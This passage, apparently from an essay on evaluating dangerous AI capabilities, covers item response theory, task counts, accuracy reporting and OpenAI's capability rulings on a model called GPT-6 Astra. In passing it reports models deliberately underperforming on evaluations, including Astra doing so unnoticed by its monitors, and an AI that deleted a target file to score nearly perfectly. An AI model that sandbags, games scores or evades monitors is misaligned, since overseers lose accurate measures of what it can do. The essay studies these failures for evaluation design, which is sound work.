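A task that a model is almost certain to pass reveals little about its ability. Suppose a model passes 98 of 100 tasks with a = 1. A model half a unit more able would pass about 99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks that the first model passes half the time, the second would pass about 62.

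The amount that a task reveals is its Fisher information. To derive it, take the slope of P, which is aP(1 − P) and measures how much a small change in ability alters the pass rate. Square it, and divide by P(1 − P), the variance of a single pass or fail. This gives

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information can be summed across tasks as long as a model's result on one doesn't affect its result on another once its ability is known. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For 100 tasks with a = 1 that a model passes half the time, the total is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If the model passes each one 98% of the time, the total is 100 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96 and the standard error is about 0.71.

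| Share of tasks the model passes | Information per task | Standard error from 100 tasks | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 120 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 280 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.048 | 0.46 | 530 |
| 98% or 2% | 0.020 | 0.71 | 1,280 |

A developer should therefore choose tasks that a model at the threshold would pass about half the time. These differ from the tasks that most models pass half the time, unless the threshold is near a typical model's ability.

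Even a large number of tasks at the wrong difficulty can give very little precision. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models behaved safely on more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in one benchmark. The fitted abilities of these 67 models still spanned nearly five units, which Spagliardi and colleagues present as extra resolution. But if every prompt had a discrimination of 1, the ability estimate for a model that handled 999 of the 1,000 safely would have a standard error of about 1, the same as from four prompts that it handled safely half the time.

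### Finding tasks of the right difficulty

A developer needs a borderline model or a good guess to know which tasks a threshold model would pass half the time. The Bookmark method, which Zieky and Perie also describe, is one way to make that guess. Judges get the questions in order of difficulty and mark the point where a borderline test taker is no longer likely to answer correctly. The method's inventors defined "likely" as a chance of at least 67%. With a = 1, a test taker has that chance on a question 0.7 units below their ability, so the best tasks for a threshold decision are slightly harder than those at the bookmark.

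The guess needn't be exact. If the tasks have a discrimination of 1 and the developer sets their difficulty one unit too low, a threshold model passes 73% of them and each gives about a fifth less information. An error of two units reduces the information by nearly three-fifths. More discriminating tasks lose a larger share of their information for the same error. A task with a = 3 gives nine times as much information as a task with a = 1 when both are at the threshold, but only about a fifth as much when both are two units away. A developer that is unsure where the threshold lies should therefore spread its tasks over a range of difficulties.

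Extreme groups can't be used to estimate task difficulties. If every weak model fails a task and every strong model passes it, the task's difficulty could lie anywhere between the two groups, just as the cutoff could. The task's discrimination is no easier to estimate, because the fit keeps improving as the curve steepens toward a vertical step. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that the discrimination estimate therefore never settles on a value.

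Estimates of item discrimination are unstable even with many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half were equally discriminating in the other. The items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With added assumptions that rule out extreme values, they kept 68% and 76%.

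Uncertainty about items' difficulty and discrimination can also change which items look most informative. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) ranked benchmark items by information twice, once ignoring this uncertainty and once averaging over it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for fairly weak models and −0.40 for fairly strong ones. A developer with a dozen models is unlikely to get a more reliable ranking, and should treat its list of the most informative tasks as provisional.

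Item response theory has mostly been used to make benchmarks cheaper to run. In adaptive testing, a program updates its estimate of a model's ability after each response, then picks the most informative item for that estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way were enough to recover the full score on several benchmarks, a saving of 97% to 99%. They tested this on models with a wide range of ability, so ten items may not be enough for a close decision. Even ten ideal items with a = 2 leave a standard error of about 0.32, a third of the spread among all the models.

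### How many tasks a decision takes

The standard error of 0.2 from 100 well-chosen tasks is about the difference in ability between a model that passes half of them and one that passes 55%. If the cutoff is 50%, the evaluation would correctly classify the model that passes 55% about 84% of the time.

If a model's true accuracy is 55% and the cutoff is 50%, the standard error of its score on 50 independent tasks is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or 7 percentage points. The cutoff is then 0.71 standard errors below the true accuracy, so the model scores on the correct side about 76% of the time. (The exact figure is 72% if 25 correct answers count as a fail and 80% if they count as a pass.) Raising this to 95% takes about 270 tasks, which makes the 5-point gap equal to 1.645 standard errors.

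| True pass rate | Correct side with 50 tasks | Tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.9% | 15 |
| 60% | 93% | 65 |
| 55% | 76% | 270 |
| 52% | 61% | 1,700 |
| 51% | 56% | 6,800 |

Halving the distance to the cutoff roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that choosing better tasks cannot avoid this in general. If a developer wants to estimate the pass rate in each of several unrelated settings, the number of tasks must grow with the number of settings and with 1 over the square of the allowed error.

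Manufacturers use a similar rule when they approve a production process only if its measured consistency exceeds a set value. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that a process whose true consistency equals that value also has about a 50% chance of approval. In its data on 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, processes close to the set value were common.

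Setting the cutoff at a low pass rate on harder tasks doesn't save effort. Low rates vary less by chance, so telling a true rate of 15% from a cutoff of 10% takes only about 140 tasks. But a step from 10% to 15% represents more than twice as much ability as a step from 50% to 55%. A model that passes 55% of tasks when a threshold model passes 50% would pass only about 12% of tasks hard enough that the threshold model passes 10%. The developer would then need about 750 tasks instead of 270 to tell the two models apart.

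A developer can save effort by starting with 50 tasks and running more only if the score falls near the cutoff. The adaptive tests in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stop when the standard error falls below a level fixed in advance. Fixing the rule beforehand is important because a developer that checks after every batch and stops as soon as the model looks safe will clear too many dangerous models.

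### When tasks are few, long or related

Realistic tests of dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network, can take a model many hours to complete and specialists weeks to build, so a developer might have only 20. With 20 independent tasks and a 50% cutoff, a model will score on the correct side at least 95% of the time only if its true success rate is above about 67% or below about 33%.

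Running the same tasks repeatedly helps less than it seems to. According to ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Decisions about danger nearly always depend on generalized accuracy, since attackers won't confine themselves to the developer's tasks.

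Suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks 20 times, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for models from the same family, the 200 attempts give as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, independent tasks. A model with a true rate of 55% over all such tasks would score on the correct side of a 50% cutoff only about two-thirds of the time. However many times the model attempted those ten tasks, the results would never give more information than 20 independent tasks would.

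Giving credit for partial progress is another option. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends several checkpoints along each task, since a model that gets 90% of the way and fails at the last step would otherwise score zero. If ten tasks have eight checkpoints each, and results within a task again have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 checkpoints give about as much information as 18 independent tasks, up from ten. But the cutoff then applies to partial progress, and whether partial progress is dangerous depends on the threat. It may be enough for a human attacker who needs help with only one step, but a model working alone must finish the task.

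Related tasks, like repeated attempts, add less information than independent tasks. If 100 hacking challenges come in ten groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 27 independent challenges. Gekker and colleagues advise developers to include overlapping tasks so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't mislead them. That check is useful, but developers should not count the overlapping tasks as extra tasks in the sample size.

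### How developers derive cutoffs now

Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models, start from the decision. They work out which attackers and scenarios matter, identify the abilities those attackers lack, and set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. They want developers to agree on that level at the design stage and to test both at that level and within a certain margin of it, which item information also supports.

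In their worked example, the threshold is a model that can write code to spread through a network and cause damage 10% of the time. They leave the number of runs per evaluation to the wider risk assessment and don't list it as a design parameter. But that number and the number of distinct tasks determine whether a developer can tell 10% from 15%.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) describes how to turn results into a capability level. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, plots the success rate at each difficulty level, and finds where the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. The difficulty at that point is the model's capability level. The method resembles item response theory, except that people assign the difficulties instead of estimating them from models' results.

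Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times, but doesn't say how many or how to put a margin of error on the capability level. With 20 independent attempts at each difficulty, a model whose true rate is 15% would score below 10% about 18% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 5% would score 10% or more about 26% of the time. The capability level could easily be off by one step. A low cutoff like 10% may still be the right choice, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, but it takes more attempts to measure.

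Some evaluators use two score ranges instead of a single cutoff. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives full credit to developers that state which scores indicate that a dangerous capability is present and which indicate that it is absent. It advises them to set these ranges before running the test. In the opening example, a developer could treat scores below 16% as ruling the capability out and scores above 79% as ruling it in. The developer's validation supports only those ranges, and all three new models would fall between them.

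Developers also reach verdicts without a cutoff. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model is "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research staff. If the model is far from the threshold, precision at the threshold hardly matters, as the Frontier Model Forum argues. The conclusion then depends on how well Anthropic can judge that distance.

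Decisions are harder when a model is close to the cutoff. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 included the hard subset of a software engineering benchmark and a virology trial aimed at its next level of safeguards. Anthropic kept the model at its existing level, ASL-3, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called "a non-trivial decision". In a case like that, the chance that a model just past the cutoff would score below it matters as much as the score.

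### Precise measurement of the wrong skill

Item response theory measures whatever ability best accounts for the pattern of passes and failures, and that may not be the dangerous ability. Models A and B, for example, would get the same θ from their virology test, no matter how informative its tasks were.

Selecting the most informative tasks can make this worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 tasks depend on general skill and ten on practical laboratory skill. If a developer estimates discriminations from models of many sizes, most of the 90 will follow the common trend more closely than the ten and get higher discriminations. Keeping the 50 most informative tasks would then probably remove the ten laboratory tasks, which are the ones that matter.

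Benchmarks don't always measure what their labels suggest. Five of the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Three of these grouped together, but AdvBench was closest to a test of health-related requests, and Do-Not-Answer was closest to a test of truthfulness. A single ability accounted for only 47% of the variation among models, and three abilities accounted for 77%.

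Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the ability shared by AdvBench and the health test "contextual harm". Of the eight benchmarks, only these two are scored by searching for particular strings of text, so the shared ability may partly reflect the scoring method.

A model may also pass a task without using the skill being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to debug a program so that its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. They also note that a well-known hacking competition, which evaluators have often used to measure cyber ability, includes general computer science puzzles such as finding a way through a maze.

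A model that deliberately does badly can also get a precise but wrong score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible on some prompts and not others, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. Detecting a model that held back equally on every item required an earlier estimate of its ability, which a developer won't have for a new model.

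*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and justify that interpretation. For a threshold decision, specialists should first decide which tasks require the dangerous skill, and the developer should then choose the most informative of those. This may leave few tasks. If only 60 of 300 are relevant, a model with a true pass rate of 55% on those 60 will score above a 50% cutoff 78% of the time. With all 300 tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 55% on the whole set would score above the cutoff 96% of the time, but its score would mostly reflect other skills.

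## Reporting accuracy and deciding when a model is near the threshold

The people who decide what to do about a model often had no part in validating the evaluation, so they depend on the validation report. If it gives only a sensitivity and a specificity, they are in the same position as Dr B with his hospital study. They also need to know how the researchers found the cases and handled unclear results, how far each case was from the capability threshold, and how accurate the evaluation was at each distance.

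### What to report about the cases

Medical researchers have a guideline for writing reports, STARD, and a set of questions for judging finished studies, QUADAS-2. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) explain QUADAS-2 in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a draft handbook chapter for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They see signs that STARD has improved reporting, but say that reports are still often too incomplete for readers to tell a sound study from a flawed one.

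The table paraphrases the QUADAS-2 questions that matter most here and suggests an equivalent for AI.

| QUADAS-2 question | Equivalent for a capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Did the study enrol a consecutive or random sample? | Did the developer validate on every model it had to decide about in some period, or on a random sample of them? |
| Did it avoid a case-control design? | Did the developer avoid picking known strong and known weak models separately? |
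| Did it avoid inappropriate exclusions? | Did the developer keep models that are awkward to test, such as those that often refuse? |
| Did researchers fix the cutoff in advance? | Did the developer set the cutoff before seeing the validation scores? |
| Did they interpret the reference standard without knowing the test result? | Did specialists label the models without seeing the scores? |
| Did they analyse every participant? | Does the report account for every model and every run? |

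The questions about sampling, case-control designs and exclusions all concern the choice of cases, and a validation on one old small model and one new large one does badly on all three. A "no" is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy figures are biased. Reitsma and colleagues give the example of researchers who draw their positives and negatives at random from one consecutive series of patients, as Biesheuvel's group did with blood clots. The answer to the case-control question is then "no", but the accuracy figures are unbiased.

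Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results makes a test look more accurate than it will be on new cases. According to Reitsma and colleagues, this bias is smaller in studies with at least 100 positives and 100 negatives. A developer who tests a dozen models and then picks the cutoff that gives the best accuracy should therefore expect lower accuracy on the next dozen.

Reviewers using QUADAS-2 also judge separately whether a study's participants match the people the reader cares about. Even if a developer validates an evaluation flawlessly on models from 2024, the results might not apply to a model from 2026.

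The report should describe how the developer found the cases instead of giving the method a label. Reitsma and colleagues warn that researchers use even the word "consecutive" loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, usefully discloses that the company built one set of safety tests around conversations its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

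Selecting cases this way also affects comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If a developer tests both only on the conversations that the old model mishandled, the old model fails all of them and the new one fails about 10%, though they are equally safe. Similarly, OpenAI expected older models to do worse on its tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) because the prompts had been designed to beat those models.

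### Accuracy at each distance from the threshold

Suppose that a developer sets its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. A panel of specialists estimates how much each of 40 models would help, without seeing the evaluation's scores. The developer could then report the results like this (the numbers are invented):

| Estimated effect on a novice's chance of success | Models | Model families | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
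|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.25 times | 14 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 to 2 times | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 times | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| More than 3 times | 12 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the unclear results, the evaluation was right about 33 of 37 models, or 89%. But it was right about only 7 of the 14 models nearest the threshold. A reader deciding about a model with an estimated effect of 1.8 should use the second figure, although it comes from only a few models in a few families. The specialists' estimates will also be least certain for these models, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

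As when grouping models to compare rankings, a model's distance from the threshold has to be estimated from something other than the evaluation's own score. Otherwise, a model that scored high by luck would count as far above the threshold.

Breakdowns like this are easy to misuse when data are scarce. Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis*, examined 100 recent meta-analyses of medical tests. Sixty-one looked for differences in accuracy between groups of studies, but each group typically contained only about six studies. Protocols were available for 43 of the 61, and only 19 of those had fully specified the comparisons in advance. Reviews that found a statistically significant difference had tried more ways of dividing the studies, as we would expect if some of the differences were due to chance. A developer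 should therefore choose a few distance bands before seeing the results, and report the number of models in each.

### Unclear results

A capability evaluation can fail to give a usable result if the software crashes, the model refuses to answer, or the evaluators suspect that it held back. The usual table of results has two rows, positive and negative, so researchers have to force unclear results into one of them or drop them. A three-row table keeps them visible:

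| Result of the evaluation | Truly past the threshold | Truly short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 5 |
| Unclear | 10 | 15 |
| Negative | 10 | 80 |

If the developer drops the unclear results, sensitivity is 80 out of 90, or 89%, and specificity is 80 out of 85, or 94%. Under the "intention to diagnose" rule, an unclear result counts as a miss if the model is past the threshold and as a false alarm if it isn't, which lowers both figures to 80%.

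Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) proposed this rule in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, the source of the heart-scan results described earlier. The gap in the area under the curve, 0.93 against 0.96 to 0.99, looks small, but it hides a large difference in errors. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*:

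| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count them all as errors (intention to diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Counting unreadable scans as errors raises the share of diseased patients the test misses from 2.0% to 8.3% and nearly doubles the false alarms.

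Ma and colleagues object that the rule makes tests look worse than they are. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and a laboratory accidentally contaminates 10% of the samples. Leaving those samples out gives the correct figures, while the rule lowers them to about 63% and 81%. Their simulations, which used these true values, confirmed that the rule's estimates are too low.

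The objection assumes, as Ma and colleagues did in every simulation, that people with unclear results would have tested positive as often as others with the same disease status. That is reasonable for contaminated samples, but not if borderline cases are more likely to give unclear results. The people with the disease who are left out would then be the ones the test was most likely to miss, so excluding them makes the test look too accurate. In AI evaluations, the assumption is reasonable for server failures but not for refusals, because a model is more likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous.

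The intention-to-diagnose rule gives a lower limit on accuracy, but nobody could use it to make a decision, because it requires knowing whether each case is truly positive. A developer that treats every unclear model as dangerous in effect counts unclear results as positive. In the invented table, that policy has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Readers can use the three-row table to calculate the accuracy of whichever policy they plan to follow.

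The same problem arises for single answers within an evaluation. Astra refused some biology questions because OpenAI had trained it to, so OpenAI reported its scores in two ways. Four tests measure whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work, and each has a cutoff based on the performance of human experts:

| Test | Cutoff | Score if refusals are wrong | Score if refusals are right |
|---|---|---|---|
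| Virology questions | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The scoring of refusals changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused or didn't fully answer the other 16. Excluding those 16 would have given a score of 86%. OpenAI instead counted them as correct, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability and is the safer choice when the danger is underestimating it.

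### Replacing one cutoff with bands

A developer that reports only whether a score was above a cutoff hides the difference between a score just past it and one far past it. Bands keep that information. Suppose that a developer has tested 100 models past the threshold and 100 short of it, spread over the distances that matter for its decisions:

| Score | Past the threshold | Short of it | Likelihood ratio |
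|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Low | 10 | 65 | 0.15 |

A band's likelihood ratio is the share of models past the threshold that score in the band, divided by the share of models short of the threshold that do. For the high band, it is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. If specialists put a new model's chance of being past the threshold at 20% before the test, its odds are 1 to 4. A high score multiplies those odds by 12, giving 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

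| Chance before the test | After a high score | After a middle score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 13% |

A middle score is no evidence either way, so a model that was probably safe before the score is just as probably safe after it. It's easy to misread such a score as a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. A single cutoff between the low and middle bands would hide that middle scores are uninformative. Its positive results would have a likelihood ratio of 90% to 35%, or about 2.6, and a developer using that ratio would wrongly raise the estimated chance for a model with a middle score from 20% to 39%.

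Clear-cut cases distort the ratios too. Suppose the developer adds 100 very strong models that all score high and 100 very weak ones that all score low. The ratio for the high band rises from 12 to 32, and the ratio for the low band falls from 0.15 to 0.06, although the evaluation hasn't changed. The middle band keeps its ratio of 1 but now contains 15% of the models instead of 30%, so the evaluation also seems to give a useful result more often.

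Small samples make the ratios very uncertain. With 100 models on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 12 runs from about 5 to 29. With ten on each side, if six of the dangerous models and one of the others score high, the ratio is 6 and the interval runs from about 0.9 to 41. A developer with so few models can say that high scores probably point towards danger, but not how strongly.

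### OpenAI's ruling on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for cyber ability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

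On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary evaluations. It kept testing Astra and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was Critical.

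One piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

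The other main evidence came from long trials on real software, in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

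These trials closely matched the ability the threshold describes, so OpenAI didn't have to infer much from a score. A successful attack on a hardened system is strong evidence of that ability, even if no one has validated the test on similar models. But the threshold's definition requires attacks on "many" systems, and OpenAI describes successes on two. Irregular tested Astra separately and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results could be right if OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI resolved the remaining doubt by classifying the model as past the threshold.

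On 22 September, OpenAI added rulings on two more models to the system card. It judged GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to be High but not Critical. For these it cites automated tests, and the results for Astra make a comparison possible:

| Test | Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Luna (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 82% | 43% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
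| Finding flaws in browser software (SEC-bench Pro) | 85% | 66% | 34% |
| Breaking out of restricted software (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Astra scored about 1.2 times as high as GPT-6 Sol on the original ExploitBench but nearly six times as high on the version with recent flaws. On the original version, prior exposure could have helped both models, and Astra had reached the maximum score.

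The table's one positive and two negatives can't show that the tests are accurate, because OpenAI used the scores to decide the labels. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that tested how well scans detect a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeon's decision to operate, which the surgeon made after looking at the scans. For Astra, the expert trials provide some evidence apart from the automated scores.

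OpenAI mainly argued that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already ruled High. Comparing a model with a close neighbour is better than comparing it with a much older one. But the argument depends on the earlier ruling being right, and small gains could add up over several releases without showing up in any single comparison. The three models below Critical each solved 1 of 22 challenges on Sandbox Bench. Their true success rates could be anywhere from near zero to 23%, so the test is little help in telling them apart.

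### Rulings on biology and AI research

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra scored above the cutoff on three of the four laboratory tests. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says that further trials with novices in real laboratories might change it. The cutoffs come from experts' scores rather than from measurements of how much models help novices. One cutoff is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, so a 91% confidence interval for that percentile runs from the sixth-highest score to the highest. All four tests cover troubleshooting laboratory work, so three results above the cutoff are weaker evidence than three independent tests would provide.

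OpenAI resolved doubt in the other direction at the Critical level for biology, which concerns helping experts develop new threats. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests, which ask models to predict the results of unpublished experiments or how well variants of a harmless virus perform. OpenAI set most of these cutoffs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult. It could not check them on a model known to be Critical, because none existed.

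There is a reasonable argument for relying on low scores here. OpenAI points out that one of the tasks, predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, is more constrained than designing something new. A model that does badly on the easier task probably can't do the harder one. A high score would be much less informative, because a model might predict well and still fail at design. Another of the four tests hardly distinguished the models. Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.528, 0.534 and 0.529, with a cutoff of 0.600.

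OpenAI ruled that Astra had not reached the High threshold for AI research. In one of the tests behind this ruling, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments (78%), which was below the cutoff. With 41 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 88%, so a cutoff of 85%, for example, would fall within it.

A low score is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold if the model can hide its ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. It also found that Astra was generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Suppose 10 more of the 100 models past the threshold in the earlier example had deliberately scored low. The ratio for the low band would rise from 0.15 to 0.31, and a model with a 20% chance of being past the threshold before the test would still have a 7%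 chance after a low score, instead of 4%. In biology, OpenAI partly guards against unintended underperformance by running its Critical tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and reporting whichever version scored closer to the cutoff.

### Treating doubtful models as past the threshold

Developers can apply the safeguards even when they are unsure a model is dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The argument for doing so is that missing a dangerous model is usually worse than restricting a safe one. A developer that considers a miss nine times as bad would apply the safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous is above 10%, as in the contrasting groups example.

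Under this rule, two models that score in the middle band can require different decisions. A model with a 20% chance before the test should get the safeguards, and one with a 5% chance should not. The middle score is no evidence either way, so the decision depends on what the developer believed beforehand. The report should state that earlier judgement and the reasons for it.

For Astra, the precaution lasted 25 days, until further tests settled the question. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept working on a model that it later ruled Critical, with controls that it considered too weak. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also lost some research time because it paused certain training runs after other models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

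The safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The system card reports results on tasks in which defenders build a harmless attack to show that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had ruled only High, completed 5% and 90%. Most of the restriction on this kind of work therefore came before the Critical ruling, and treating Astra as Critical restricted these users only slightly more.

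Precaution can also make it less obvious that a test no longer informs the decision. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being past the threshold and uses the 10% rule. Even a low score leaves a 13% chance, so the developer will apply the safeguards whatever the result. With these bands and this rule, a score can change the decision only if the developer's initial estimate is between about 1% and 42%. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* makes a similar calculation, using two probabilities of disease after a scan to define when doctors should offer one.

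OpenAI's biology tests at the High level may be in this position. OpenAI suspects that two of the four can no longer distinguish its models and is considering retiring them. Counting refusals as right answers makes this worse, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training that made Astra refuse more. The precautionary ruling stays the same as the tests become less informative, so readers can't tell from the ruling that the tests have stopped working.

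When a developer applies the precaution, it can reduce this risk by stating what result would lead it to lift the precaution. If no score on the existing tests would be enough, the money is better spent on a harder test or a laboratory trial. OpenAI has named laboratory trials as evidence that could change its biology ruling. To make a firm commitment, it would also have to say how large an effect would count and when it expects to know.
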